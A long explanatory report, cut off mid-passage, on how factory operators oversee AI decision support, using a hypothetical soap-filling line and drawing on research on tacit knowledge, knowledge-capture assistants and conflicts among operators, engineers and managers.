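# Human oversight of AI decision support in factories: operators' tacit knowledge, conflicts with automated recommendations, and design

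## What does a factory operator do, and what does AI decision support add?

AI decision support in manufacturing is software that recommends a machine setting, a diagnosis or a judgement about a product and leaves the action to a person. That person is usually an operator, who sets up, runs and troubleshoots a machine or production line during a shift. Manufacturers adopt such software to cut waste and stoppages, and to make up for a shortage of experienced staff. Because the software is sometimes wrong, operators have to monitor its output, decide whether it is acceptable, and intervene when it is not. This work is usually called human oversight. How well operators can do it depends on what they know about their machines (including tacit knowledge, which shows in their work but is not fully contained in any manual), on what the screens show them, and on whether they have the time and authority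 to act.

### A shift on a filling line

In a hypothetical factory, one operator runs a line that fills half-litre bottles with liquid hand soap at 120 bottles a minute. A filler with twelve nozzles measures out the soap, and other machines cap and label the bottles. A checkweigher then weighs each bottle and a camera photographs it.

An operator has to switch a bottling line from one soap to another. The operator flushes the pipes, loads new caps and labels, calls up the stored settings for the product and runs a few dozen bottles to test them. The soap came from a cold tank and flows slowly, so valves that open for the stored 3.9 seconds let too little through. The operator lengthens the time to 4.0 seconds, weighs more bottles and starts production.

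For the next few hours the operator mostly watches, listens and walks around, occasionally making a small adjustment, such as moving back a label guide that has shifted sideways or slowing a conveyor that runs slightly too fast for the capper. Around ten the capper jams. The line stops, and an alarm code shows which sensor tripped but not why. The operator clears the jam, finds two caps with ragged edges, sets that whole box aside and restarts the line. The next operator arrives at two. In five minutes beside the machine, the first operator tells them about the bad box of caps and about nozzle 7, which has begun to spray at a slight angle, neither of which is in the log.

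Several layers of equipment lie between the operator and the soap. At the bottom, sensors measure weight, temperature and position, while valves and motors move the product. A controller, which is a small industrial computer, reads the sensors and switches the valves and motors according to a fixed program, many times a second. The operator monitors and adjusts the machine through the screens and controls of the human-machine interface (HMI). Above that, production software holds orders and stored settings and records what the line made. Engineers and managers mostly see the line through this software. An interlock, which is separate from these layers, is a protective device that stops or blocks a dangerous action whatever the operator or the AI decides. For example, when someone opens the filler's guard door, the machine stops, and nothing entered on a screen can restart it until the door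 is shut.

### Four kinds of AI support

AI decision support typically sits beside the production software. It takes data from the layers below and puts its output on the HMI or on a tablet. Four kinds matter for operators, and on the soap line they would look like this:

| Kind of support | Input | Output | Decision left to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings | Recent bottle weights, soap temperature, line speed, past settings and their results | "Open the valves for 4.01 seconds instead of 4.00" | Accept, change or reject the setting |
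| Fault diagnosis and maintenance warnings | Vibration and temperature of the capper, repair records | A probable fault, or an estimate of how long a part will last | Stop now, run on until the break, or call maintenance |
| Visual quality inspection | A photograph of every bottle | Pass or reject, with the suspect area marked | Whether the rejects are genuine, and whether to stop the line or hold back finished goods |
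| Language-model assistant | A question in plain words, plus manuals, work orders and notes on past repairs | A written answer, ideally with the passages behind it | Whether the answer fits this machine, and whether to act on it |

Software can recommend settings by searching for the combination that gives the least scrap or the lowest cost. The OECD's *AI in manufacturing*, a review of AI use in European industry, lists difficulties with this approach: failed experiments on a real line spoil product, complex processes are hard to simulate, results come back slowly, and operators resist.

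In fault diagnosis, engineers train a model on past cases to distinguish problems that can produce similar vibration, such as an unbalanced or misaligned shaft, poor lubrication and a worn bearing. But reliable machines seldom break, so there are few cases to train on. The OECD also notes that false alarms waste time and reduce users' trust, while missed faults lead to the breakdowns the system is meant to prevent.

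In visual inspection, the line moves too fast for the operator to check each bottle. On the soap line, the camera has half a second per bottle, and a gate pushes rejects off the belt before anyone could look at them. The operator can still watch for patterns in the rejects. Forty rejects in ten minutes for crooked labels may mean that the labels are crooked or that a lamp has slipped, since changes in lighting are a known source of error. Accuracy seems to have improved a good deal. PMMI's *Building An AI Advantage In Packaging Equipment* (2026), a white paper from the packaging machinery trade association, draws on 14 interviews. Participants put defect detection above 99% and said that false rejections had fallen by up to half. Some of them sell these systems, so these are probably figures for good installations. If one soap bottle in 200 had a defect, the line would make 36 defective bottles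 an hour, and a system that caught 99% of them would still miss about one every three hours.

Language-model assistants use a method called retrieval-augmented generation to answer questions from the factory's own documents. *FactoryLLM* (Pulse, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents an open test bench for such assistants. The software cuts manuals into overlapping pieces of 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and stores each piece with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts each question into numbers in the same way, finds the ten pieces whose numbers are closest, and passes them to the language model, which uses them to write an answer. If the search finds nothing relevant, the user gets a notice instead of an answer.

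They then put 30 maintenance questions to three open-weight models from 2025, using about 600 pages of documentation for a transport robot and its planning software. Every question needed both manuals. All three models scored above 0.88 out of 1 for groundedness, or how well the retrieved text supports the answer. The scores came from automated metrics based on language models, with no reference answers, so a high score does not show that the advice would have fixed the robot. The much stronger models of late 2026 would presumably do better, but no model can retrieve a repair that nobody wrote down.

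### From advisory mode to closed loop

In advisory mode the system recommends a change and a person makes it, while in a closed loop the system changes the settings itself. Factories have long used closed loops. An ordinary controller, for example, holds the soap at 25 degrees by switching a heater on and off without anyone approving each switch. AI widens the range of decisions that software could take over to include ones for which no engineer wrote a fixed rule.

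There are steps in between. On the soap line, the software might only show that weights are drifting. It might recommend a new opening time, or prepare the change and wait for the operator to approve it with a button. It might make the change itself within limits set by an engineer, say 3.9 to 4.1 seconds, and call the operator only when a change would fall outside them. Or it might adjust the time freely, limited only by the interlocks. Once the software makes changes itself, the operator checks them afterwards and learns of a bad decision from bottles that have already been filled.

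Advisory systems also differ in how they present advice. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool in a power-grid control room that presents evidence for and against several options, whereas most tools present one recommendation to accept or reject. This is meant to reduce both over-reliance (following wrong recommendations) and under-reliance (rejecting right ones). A grid controller often has several plausible remedies to compare, but that much deliberation would probably be excessive for adjusting a valve by a hundredth of a second.

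### Monitoring, deciding and intervening

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the likelihood and severity of harm. An organisation therefore has to assign oversight to particular people and train them for it, and should judge its success by whether it reduces harm. The paper describes oversight as a loop in which overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then monitor the effects. One person can be both the user of a system and its overseer, as the operator on the soap line is. The paper's worked cases come from hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, so the factory version here is only an illustration.

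At 3 p.m., the average bottle weight has fallen to 1 gram below target. The software recommends opening all twelve valves for 4.01 seconds instead of 4.00, which it correctly calculates would add about a gram to each bottle.

Monitoring here includes checking the process as well as reading the recommendation. The operator remembers the remark about nozzle 7, takes twelve bottles in a row, one from each nozzle, and weighs them on a bench scale. Eleven are on target, but the bottle from nozzle 7 is 12 grams light because dried soap is clogging the nozzle. This lowers the average by 1 gram, but the bottle still passes the checkweigher, whose limit on this line is 15 grams.

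The operator next considers the risk of accepting the recommendation. With a longer valve time, the eleven good nozzles would each overfill by a gram, giving away nearly 7 kilograms of soap an hour, and nozzle 7 would still be 11 grams short. As nozzle 7 continued to clog, the average would fall again and the software would recommend an even longer valve time, further delaying discovery of the fault. The operator decides to override the recommendation, meaning to reject or change it, and intervenes by leaving the valve time alone, stopping the filler and cleaning the nozzle. The operator then weighs twelve more bottles to check whether that worked.

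The operator can also tell the process engineer that the software receives only average weights. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which retrains or redesigns the system so that the same error does not return. They add a compliance layer for legal and contractual duties. If the engineer supplies the software with weights for each nozzle, the next operator won't need the bench scale to find this fault.

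According to Gaube and colleagues, oversight like this works only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it, interprets it correctly, is able to act on it, and has an intervention that is feasible at that moment. On the soap line, any one of these conditions could fail. The scale might be in a locked laboratory. The operator might not know that the software works from an average, and so mistake the recommendation for a judgement about every nozzle. Or the operator might understand everything and still accept the recommendation, because only a supervisor may stop the filler and the shift is already behind its target.

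### How far factories use it

Official statistics show that few manufacturers use AI, especially in production. According to the OECD, 10.6% of EU manufacturers with ten or more employees used any AI in 2024, up from about 7% in 2021. Only 2.8% used it for production processes, a category that includes predictive maintenance, quality control and autonomous robots. In food processing, 7% used AI for any purpose. These figures are now out of date, since the EU share across all sectors rose from about 13% in 2024 to 20.0% in 2025, according to data.europa.eu. The pattern is similar in the United States. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used a Census Bureau survey to estimate that about 18% of all firms use AI. Manufacturing was behind the knowledge industries, and production was among the business functions least likely to use it.

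Industry surveys give far higher numbers than the official figures. In the Manufacturing Leadership Council's *Survey* (2026), 76% of manufacturers reported using vision systems and 66% reported using machine learning. I would guess the gap comes largely from differences in who answers and what counts as use.

 

Official samples include many small firms, while the Council, part of the US National Association of Manufacturers, tends to reach companies that already have digital programmes. A company can also answer yes if it has only one camera in one plant. Of the same respondents, 51% said they were still learning or experimenting in their digital efforts as a whole, and 49% said they were scaling up.

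Deloitte's *2025 smart manufacturing survey* (2025) is more informative here because it separates pilots from wider use. It found that 29% of respondents were using machine learning and related AI at facility or network level, and another 23% were running pilots. Generative AI was more often in pilots (38%) than deployed (24%).

Of the four kinds of support, visual inspection is the most likely to be routine, at least in larger companies. Predictive maintenance is also a mature application, but recent numbers are scarce. The widely repeated figure that 43% of consumer packaged goods companies use it comes from a 2022 PMMI report, though it still appears in 2026 coverage such as Resource Recycling (2026). Adoption of recommended settings is the hardest to estimate, because the EU's 2.8% figure for production processes covers much else too. Manufacturing Leadership Council respondents expect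 adaptive process control to be among the technologies that grow most by 2028, which suggests that few have it at scale now.

Assistants that answer from factory documents are newer and seem to be spreading quickly. None of the companies that PMMI interviewed in 2024 had a tool for capturing and sharing staff knowledge; by 2026 several did, and all the manufacturers among them were exploring one. Workers are also adopting generative AI. Among the large sectors compared in the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), work-related use grew fastest in manufacturing, though it was highest in finance and professional services. Companies that build packaging machines are mostly at an earlier stage of adding AI to their products. In PMMI's *2026 Innovation for Packaging and Processing OEMs* (2026), 10% had put AI into products or customer services, while 37% used it only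 internally.

AI still rarely runs closed loops across a whole plant. Lee, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* that many firms are stuck in isolated pilots, and one chapter of the roadmap treats systems that act autonomously on the shop floor as a research prospect. A product manager at an automation company, interviewed for the PMMI white paper and quoted in OEM Magazine's *From Skepticism to Support*, described plant-wide systems that balance output, quality, cost and energy as specialised installations today and predicted that they would be standard within five years, though the company sells such systems.

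## What do operators know that is not in the plant's data or manuals?

On the soap line, the operator overrode the software partly because of a remark a colleague had made beside the machine an hour earlier. That information was in neither the log nor the average weights. Some of what operators know is like that remark, a plain fact that anyone could have typed in. Some of it is much more difficult to pass on, such as how hard they can pull on a jammed cap without tearing it. Researchers call both kinds tacit knowledge, which causes much of the confusion about whether software can "capture" it.

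### What makes knowledge tacit

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who turned to philosophy. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among thousands but cannot say how they do it. Polanyi explained that skilled people use their awareness of one thing to attend to another. Someone driving in a nail watches the nail, and notices the pressure of the handle in their palm only as part of hitting it. If they switch their attention to the palm, they will probably miss. Similarly, an operator listening to a capper uses the sound to attend to the caps, and might struggle to describe the sound itself.

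Knowing the rule behind a skill is not enough to perform it. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi worked out the rule cyclists follow to stay upright. When the bicycle tips to one side, the rider steers towards that side. For a given angle of tilt, the curvature of the turn is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so a rider at 10 kilometres an hour has to turn four times as sharply as one at 20. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off.

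The sociologist Harry Collins thought that the bicycle had misled people, because knowledge can stay unspoken for quite different reasons. *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) separates three:

- **Relational** tacit knowledge is what someone could say but has not said. They may be keeping it secret, or may not realise that it matters. In the 1970s Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser, and found that none succeeded from published papers alone. One reason was that a certain electrical lead had to be short, which some of the successful builders had got right without knowing that it was important.
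- **Somatic** tacit knowledge lies in the body, as in balancing on a bicycle. People cannot use Polanyi's formula because they cannot calculate fast enough. A machine can, so Collins saw no reason in principle why machines could not acquire skills of this kind.
- **Collective** tacit knowledge lies in a community. Cycling in traffic requires a sense of what other road users expect, which varies between cities and changes over time. People pick it up by living among those who share it, and Collins doubted that a machine could.

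On the soap line, the state of nozzle 7 was relational knowledge until the first operator mentioned it. Knowing how to free a cap without tearing it is somatic knowledge. Knowing how crooked a label can be before anyone minds is collective knowledge, since it depends on recent customer complaints and what the other shifts let through.

### Waiting to be written down, or lost in the writing

Engineers mostly use "tacit" for knowledge that nobody has recorded yet. *A Work-Centered Approach for Cyber-Physical-Social System Design* (Cabour, Ledoux and Bassetto, 2021) quotes an automation engineer who wanted to know what inspectors do when the manual gives no criteria for a defect: "If we have this information, we'll code it." Sociologists tend to use the word for knowledge that may never be fully put into words. In *Social Science Contributions to Engineering Projects* (2018), Müller and Passoth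 describe running into this difference as the sociologists on a smart-factory research project. Their use of the term covers body movements, ways of sensing, and habits of communication that the people involved could not spell out.

The management theorists Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi took a position in between. They held that people can express rules of thumb and tricks of the trade but not movement skills or physical experience, according to the summary in *Tacit Knowledge Elicitation for Shop-floor Workers with an Intelligent Assistant* (Kernan Freire, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Nonaka and Takeuchi's best-known case is a home bread machine that the Japanese company Matsushita developed in the 1980s. Early versions kneaded badly. A software developer, Ikuko Tanaka, trained with a hotel baker and noticed that the baker twisted the dough while stretching it. The engineers then added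 ribs inside the machine to get the same effect, and the bread improved.

Nonaka and Takeuchi saw the bread-making machine as a baker's tacit knowledge made explicit and built into a product. Rodrigo Ribeiro and Harry Collins disagreed in *The Bread-Making Machine* (2007), arguing that the machine imitates one part of what the baker does and the people around it supply the rest, from measuring the ingredients to judging the loaf.

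The disagreement matters to anyone buying software meant to capture operators' knowledge. The engineers think this knowledge can be captured by asking enough questions, and that a good enough database could stand in for the expert. The sociologists think the record mainly helps people who already have some of the skill. For example, "Slow the filler when the soap looks stringy" is useful advice to someone who has seen stringy soap. The engineers seem right about relational knowledge, such as knowing about a blocked nozzle or a bad box of caps. The sociologists' warning is a good one for bodily skill, and a factory should test captured advice on novices before relying on it to train them.

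### Pulp mills, machine tools and jet engines

Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) describes American pulp and paper mills in the early 1980s, when companies were moving operators from the machines into control rooms. Before the move, operators had judged the process by touch, smell and sound. One operator could estimate the moisture of a roll of pulp by slapping it, and another judged paper by the static electricity around the rollers. Zuboff called this action-centred skill because people acquire and show it by acting in the presence of the materials and machines.

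In the control room, operators had to work out from numbers what was happening on the mill floor. Zuboff called this ability intellective skill. Many operators distrusted the numbers at first and wanted to go and look. Those who had worked on the floor could connect a reading with a remembered smell or texture, which newcomers could not do. But operators also gained something from the screens, which showed relationships between distant parts of the mill that nobody could have felt by hand.

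From the 1980s, the German sociologist Fritz Böhle and colleagues studied machinists at computer-controlled machine tools and operators in chemical plants. Böhle found that feeling and intuition remain part of the work even when the controls are digital. A machinist might hear that a cutting tool was going blunt and slow it down before any display showed a problem. Böhle described people who perceive with several senses at once, think in images and remembered episodes, and proceed by trying something and seeing how the machine responds. He considered this a competent way to handle events that planners had not foreseen, rather than a leftover from craft work. Film-plant operators similarly use touch, smell and sound. Enclosing a machine to keep the noise in can therefore also remove information.

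Zuboff's and Böhle's studies show how operators work and what they notice, but do not measure how often operators' hunches are right. Factory managers would need to know that before letting operators overrule software on a hunch.

Cabour and colleagues studied a single job in more detail, as part of a project to automate inspection at a Canadian plant that overhauls jet engines. Inspectors there look for damage on each part and decide whether it is acceptable, repairable or unusable. The researchers read the manuals first, then spent nearly 58 hours over 59 sessions with inspectors and the people around them. They followed inspectors silently, asked them to think aloud, and later reviewed records of their work with them. They also staged inspections in which two experienced inspectors recorded every defect on four fan blades and a turbine shaft, and others then examined the same parts while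 thinking aloud, sometimes with information withheld.

In one log, an inspector turning a part under a spotlight stops to touch a spot, reports a sharp edge, and says "It's probably a nick". The inspector then confirms it with a magnifying glass. A nick pushes metal up around its rim, whereas a dent pushes it sideways, and inspectors feel for the difference with a finger or a stylus. The limits depend on the type of damage, so one mark may be repairable when another of the same width and depth is not.

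Much of the inspectors' knowledge went beyond manual skill. Before ordering a repair, they considered whether one already on the list would also remove the defect, since each polishing takes off metal and shortens the part's life. They asked each other about similar cases. If marks looked like handling damage rather than wear from flight, they could warn the engineers that something in the plant was scratching parts. These findings come from one site and a few of its more than 1,000 types of part, and the paper was written before anyone had tested a system built on them.

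Operators may also rely on tacit knowledge because the documents are poor. Johnson, Fletcher and colleagues studied two British aerospace cases in *How and Why We Need to Capture Tacit Knowledge in Manufacturing* (2019) and found that inspectors needed tacit skill most where the inspection standard was vague or left more to interpretation. A better standard would presumably remove some of that need. Tacit knowledge can also be wrong. They cite typical error rates of 20% to 30% for human visual inspection and warn that inspectors' personal criteria can drift.

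### Ways of getting at it

Interviews are the cheapest method, but they mostly capture what people already know how to say. If a researcher asked the soap-line operator how to set the filler, the operator would probably describe the stored settings and the test bottles but might not think to mention listening for the valves. An observer can notice habits that people forget to mention, but may see an inspector touch a blade without knowing what the inspector felt or why they stopped there.

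Asking operators to think aloud reveals some of the reasons for what they do. In Connected Everything's *case study capturing craft expertise* (2018), three machinists thought aloud while polishing a piece of glass, so that software could copy their judgement of when the surface was good enough. The method works best for decisions that people make slowly, because talking can disturb a fast movement. Some of what guides the hand is also never put into words.

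In self-confrontation, the researcher records the work and later plays it back, asking the worker about particular moments, including movements the worker makes automatically. This avoids interrupting the work. In a variant, a colleague comments on the recording instead. However, video doesn't capture smell or vibration, and people explaining their own actions afterwards can give reasons that played no part at the time.

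A researcher can also take part in the work, as Tanaka did with the baker. This probably comes closest to capturing bodily skill, but it takes weeks or months. The researcher may learn only a beginner's version of the job, and still has to put it into words.

Kernan Freire, Wang and colleagues proposed a chatbot that would prompt operators to reflect on their work. At the end of a batch, it compares the operator's results with past batches and shows a graph of speed, stoppages, changed settings and the weights of individual containers. It then asks how the operator contributed to the results and why they made a particular change when they did. A language model extracts machine names, actions and solutions from the answers and stores them for others to use. The paper describes the design and a plan for testing it but reports no results. The team expected the chatbot to collect lower-quality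 knowledge than a human analyst would. They were using gpt-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, and a model from late 2026 would ask far better follow-up questions. It still could not ask about anything the data didn't record, such as an operator wiping a nozzle with a rag.

All these methods depend on people being willing to talk. Kernan Freire and colleagues point out that workers may hold back what they know because they fear being replaced. Müller and Passoth report that it was important to guarantee that nobody would use the interviews to assess operators.

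The savings from collecting this knowledge can also be modest. Rosário, Kipper and colleagues (2015), in *Methodology for acquisition of collective tacit knowledge*, gathered workers' knowledge about the causes of defects and reported that rework costs fell by US$17,780.95 between August 2010 and October 2011. Other factors could also have caused a drop of that size over fourteen months.

### Two systems for passing it on

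Hoerner, Schamberger and Bodendorf (2023), in *Using Tacit Expert Knowledge to Support Shop-floor Operators*, built an assistance system for a continuous manufacturing process. It covers anomalies, when the process departs from normal and an experienced operator knows what to try. Shop-floor workers helped to develop the prototype, and the researchers evaluated it with production performance figures. A project page that appears to describe the same system, FAU's *Knowledge-based anomaly correction in continuous manufacturing processes*, lists its four parts as drawing out, combining, prioritising and updating knowledge. *Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (2024), which deals with later work in detergent factories, points out that people still do the drawing out. This takes a lot of work on a line where products and settings keep changing.

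CLAICA is a cognitive assistant, a conversational AI system designed to collect knowledge from operators without an analyst and share it with others. Kernan Freire, Niforatos and colleagues developed it with a detergent producer (*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating CLAICA*, 2023). The producer's line could break down 30 times in an eight-hour shift, so many problems went unrecorded. When an operator reports a fault, CLAICA prompts them for the symptom, cause and solution. It stores these as linked entries, so a later search for the symptom can find the solution. Operators can also share machine settings and rate them from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 withdraws the setting until a person reviews it.

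Only 12 of the study's 83 participants were factory employees, and the rest were human-computer interaction researchers and master's students. After watching a video of a simulated production line, participants had about ten minutes for eight tasks, such as finding instructions or entering new settings. The factory employees completed about as many tasks as the others but were slower, with a median of 503 seconds against 381. They still rated CLAICA's usability at 74 out of 100, while the others gave it 49. The employees were older on average and may have been comparing CLAICA with worse software at work. They may also have wanted a tool for their colleagues to succeed.

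About a quarter of the comments were about CLAICA's failure to understand different ways of saying the same thing. Its developers had given it only 20 to 50 example sentences for each type of request, and current language models have largely removed that problem. The study's more serious limitation is that no participant had to share their own knowledge or act on the advice. It therefore tested whether people could use the chat window, but not whether the system could capture tacit knowledge.

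It also left open who owns knowledge once an operator has shared it. An operator who teaches the assistant becomes easier to replace, so the partner factory paid monthly rewards for the best contributions. The operators interviewed during the design work were proud of not needing instructions. They thought such a system might help novices but, unlike some shift leaders, did not think it would help experts.

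### Can software take over tacit skill?

An operator's inability to explain a skill is weak evidence that software cannot acquire it. The traditional argument that tacit skills cannot be automated is roughly that a programmer has to write down the rules for a task, and people cannot state the rules behind these skills. The economist David Autor named this "Polanyi's paradox" in 2014. But a machine learning model can learn from examples without anyone stating a rule. Phones now recognise faces, which was Polanyi's own example of a tacit skill.

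Operators' knowledge is often missing from the plant's data because the plant lacks a sensor or reading, such as the weight from each nozzle on the soap line. At the engine plant, an engineer said that camera images sometimes did not show damage on the edges of parts. An inspector can feel a raised rim there, and a fine enough 3D scan could also measure it.

Maintenance records often leave out the root cause of a breakdown, so a model cannot learn from them what was wrong. Models also have too few past breakdowns to train on.

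Inspectors at the engine plant sometimes removed a small defect with sandpaper on the spot. Cabour and colleagues expected the automated system to order more formal repairs because it would not sand parts itself. Someone could presumably build a robot that does, but it may never be worth the money for a rare defect on one part in a thousand.

Collins's collective knowledge is the best candidate for something that data could not capture even in principle. Language models have weakened even this case by learning many social conventions from text. The conventions of one shift in one factory are seldom written down, but the problem is again missing data, and recordings of shift handovers could supply some of it if operators agreed. Even with those recordings, someone would still have to decide how crooked a label can be when customers start to object, because last year's data do not contain the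 answer.

Automation has recently advanced most visibly in bodily skill. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) announced a Google DeepMind model that controls robots from camera images and instructions. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded 96% of the time, but that the company did not disclose the number of attempts, the duration or the pace of the line. If the 96% refers to single picks and a container holds ten brackets, about one container in three would contain a mistake.

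Results on other tasks varied more. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports success rates of 93% for closing a toolbox lid (up from 0% with the previous model), 75% for taking down a hanging cup (up from 29%) and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan (up from 0%). Training robots is also getting easier. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) said one of its models could adapt to a new robot body with a few hours of data.

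These results are strong evidence against any claim that handling skill is beyond machines. They are less relevant to oversight, because the robot had a known set of brackets and a correct place for each, and the reported success rate does not show whether it would notice that a whole batch was slightly misshapen.

The same distinction applies to inspection. The detection rates that PMMI's interviewees report make it hard to still call human visual inspection superior to the automated alternatives, as Johnson and colleagues did in 2019. But inspectors at the engine plant do more than find marks. A system that took over the rest of their job would also need the part's repair history, the list of planned repairs and the engineers' latest view of what is acceptable. Software could in principle use all of this information, but someone has to connect it and keep it up to date.

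Operators' claims that their work cannot be automated warrant some caution. Müller and Passoth note that operators have a strategic reason to avoid describing their work as trivial, and that parts of it could be standardised more than the interviews suggested. But they also found some basis for the claim. The formal model of the plant, the explicit description its automation relies on, never quite matches the physical machinery, which wears and reacts to the weather and to each batch of material. Operators compensate for the mismatch, and do so best in conditions they have met before. During experimental production runs in the same project, they could not apply their experience successfully, and the results did not fully confirm the formal models either. In conditions that are new to both the software and the operator, a wrong recommendation could easily go unnoticed.

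## Why do operators, engineers and managers disagree about how to run a line?

Suppose cleaning nozzle 7 on the soap line stopped the filler for 12 minutes. At 120 bottles a minute, the line would have filled 1,440 bottles in that time, and the operator's colleagues could reasonably disagree about whether the cleaning was worth the stop.

The production manager might point out that the setting the software recommended would have wasted less than 7 kilograms of soap an hour, enough for about 13 bottles, and that the line had an order to finish. The operator could answer that the nozzle was getting worse. Once its bottles were more than 15 grams light, the checkweigher would reject one bottle in twelve, or ten a minute. Within two and a half hours, the rejects would outnumber the bottles lost by stopping the line. The process engineer might agree about the nozzle but complain that the operator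 had overridden the software without recording why, so the next shift would get the same bad recommendation.

Operators, engineers and managers each know something the others may not. The manager knows when the customer needs the soap, the operator has seen how fast the nozzle clogs, and the engineer knows which data reach the software. Field studies of factories describe many disagreements of this kind, along with others about status, surveillance and jobs.

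### The machine in the model and the machine on the floor

The most detailed study of the conflict between operators and engineers comes from IMPROVE, a European research project on modelling and decision support for highly automated factories. Müller and Passoth joined it as sociologists to study how people and machines worked together and to help design a training centre for operators. Their 2018 study draws on interviews with three operators and eight technicians, which were conducted by project partners who were designing the human-machine interface. It also uses 29 internal documents, such as project plans and draft screens, notes from three project meetings and on the interview situation, and eight memos recording the sociologists' own reasoning. They grouped passages with similar meanings and compared them.

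One of their main findings was the gap between the formal model of the plant and the physical machinery. For example, the model of a machine that makes film may relate the width of an opening to the diameter of the film that comes out, although other things also affect the film.

Müller and Passoth explained the gap using systems theory, a branch of sociology concerned with how a system separates itself from its environment. An engineer's model doesn't account for random wear, so a worn roller belongs to the model's environment even though it is part of the machine. This helps explain how an engineer and an operator can disagree about whether the same machine's settings are correct. The engineer may mean that they are correct for the machine as designed, while the operator is thinking of the machine as it is today.

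The theory also suggests a mistake each side could make. An engineer could disrupt production to make the plant match the model, for example by insisting on a clean trial run during a rush order. An operator could keep compensating for a worn part so skilfully that nobody replaces it.

Müller and Passoth describe the resulting conflict as one between formal, educated expertise and practical expertise. They also describe it as one between the people who design and install plants and those who maintain them and keep them running, which puts maintenance technicians on the operators' side.

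### "Everyone does it differently"

The operators in the IMPROVE interviews compared their work to driving a car, which many people do, each in their own way. They said that anyone who asked an operator about a problem would get at least one opinion and probably several. They also talked about feeling the temperature and tension of the film.

Operators stressed their individuality when the conversation reached things they did by feel, but not when they described their skills in general. An engineer might hear "everyone does it differently" as an excuse for ignoring procedures, but Müller and Passoth thought there was more to it. Practice theory, which looks for knowledge in what people do rather than in what they say, suggests that people may use the phrase when they can't put a practice into words. If so, it could show an interviewer when to stop asking questions and go and watch.

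One operator, who had a reputation for understanding the technology the way the engineers did, also said in an interview that running the plant in practice required a particular touch. This is some evidence that operators don't talk this way only because they lack technical training, though it comes from one person.

Operators can also develop different methods because several methods work. Suppose bottles on the soap line are slightly light on a cold morning. One operator lengthens the valve time, sees the weights recover, and concludes that the valves need longer in winter. On another cold morning, a second operator warms the soap, sees the weights recover, and concludes that the tank is too cold. Each has experience to support their view, but neither has tested it against the other's. An engineer reading the log sees two people treating the same fault differently. The question of whether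 a line has one best practice also came up in detergent factories that tried AI assistants.

The engineer has a fair case for standardising here. If both methods restore the weight but heating the tank takes an hour, the factory should probably adopt the valve adjustment. Müller and Passoth thought parts of the work could be standardised, and noted that operators in a plant shared a vocabulary and a general picture of how the plant worked.

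The operators emphasised that software could not do everything they did. Operators have an interest in seeming indispensable, but they could also be right that the plant needs them and wrong about why. Müller and Passoth thought the limits to automation were less purely technical than the operators suggested. A company may decide that another sensor costs too much, or may need a person to be accountable for a decision. These limits can change without any advance in AI, for instance when sensors get cheaper.

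Neither the operators' experience nor the formal models fully held up in the experimental production runs described in the previous section. This may be because operators' rules of thumb and engineers' models both come mostly from normal production. It suggests that neither seniority nor technical qualifications should settle a disagreement about a new material or product, and that the factory should run a small trial instead.

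### Who caused the result?

When a batch goes wrong after an operator accepts a recommendation, the engineer may blame the operator and the operator may blame the software. Müller and Passoth used a third theory, actor-network theory, which treats an action as the joint product of people and things. A standard example is a car that will not drive until the driver fastens the seat belt. The driver buckles up to get going, and is safer as a result. Engineers, regulators and the car's design all contributed to this action.

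In a factory, the HMI similarly affects what operators do. If accepting a recommendation takes one tap and rejecting it requires a written reason, some hurried operators will accept recommendations they doubt. A manager who later counts the acceptances might take them as a sign of trust. The theory doesn't determine who should answer for the bad batch, but it is useful as a warning against looking for only one cause.

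Müller and Passoth observed that operators and plants had adapted to each other over time, which helps explain why replacing a screen or a control can provoke so much argument. Operators used to adjust mechanical parts, such as a V-belt, partly by feel. Most human-machine interfaces in smart factories replace this with fairly abstract numbers. An engineer may see this as a more precise way to make the same adjustment, but the operator has lost a way of checking the belt.

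The IMPROVE study has considerable limits. The researchers interviewed only three operators, though all three made the same points. The interviewers were developing the HMI, which may have encouraged operators to stress what software could not do. The decision-support system was still in development, so the study could not show how people treated its advice during normal production. The paper also aims to persuade engineers that sociology is useful to them, which gave its authors a reason to look for knowledge that engineering methods miss.

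There is little doubt that a model differs from a real machine, but the study does not show how often the difference matters or how often operators correct for it successfully. It also contains little about managers, and other fieldwork is more helpful on them.

### Upstairs and downstairs

Engineers and managers depend on records that operators help to make, and conflict with operators can make those records worse. In September 2018, the ethnographer Mörike spent two weeks at a German metal company with about 130 employees, following ten of them for more than 90 hours in total. Planners and design engineers worked upstairs from the production hall. Employees called the two areas *oben* (above) and *unten* (below), and used the same words for the people in them. One production worker said the planners worked "far from reality". An office employee could not understand why anyone would want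 to watch a lathe operator for a whole day.

The company planned orders in its enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which holds orders, stock and schedules. Once a job reached the factory hall, it continued on paper, and the planners could not follow its progress until a worker logged the results at a terminal. In one case, a planner had increased a job from 20 pieces to 40, but the system showed only 20. The planner went to ask the machine operator, who said that all 40 were done. Checking would have meant searching the whole hall, and some of the parts might already have gone into finished products, so the planner typed in 40.

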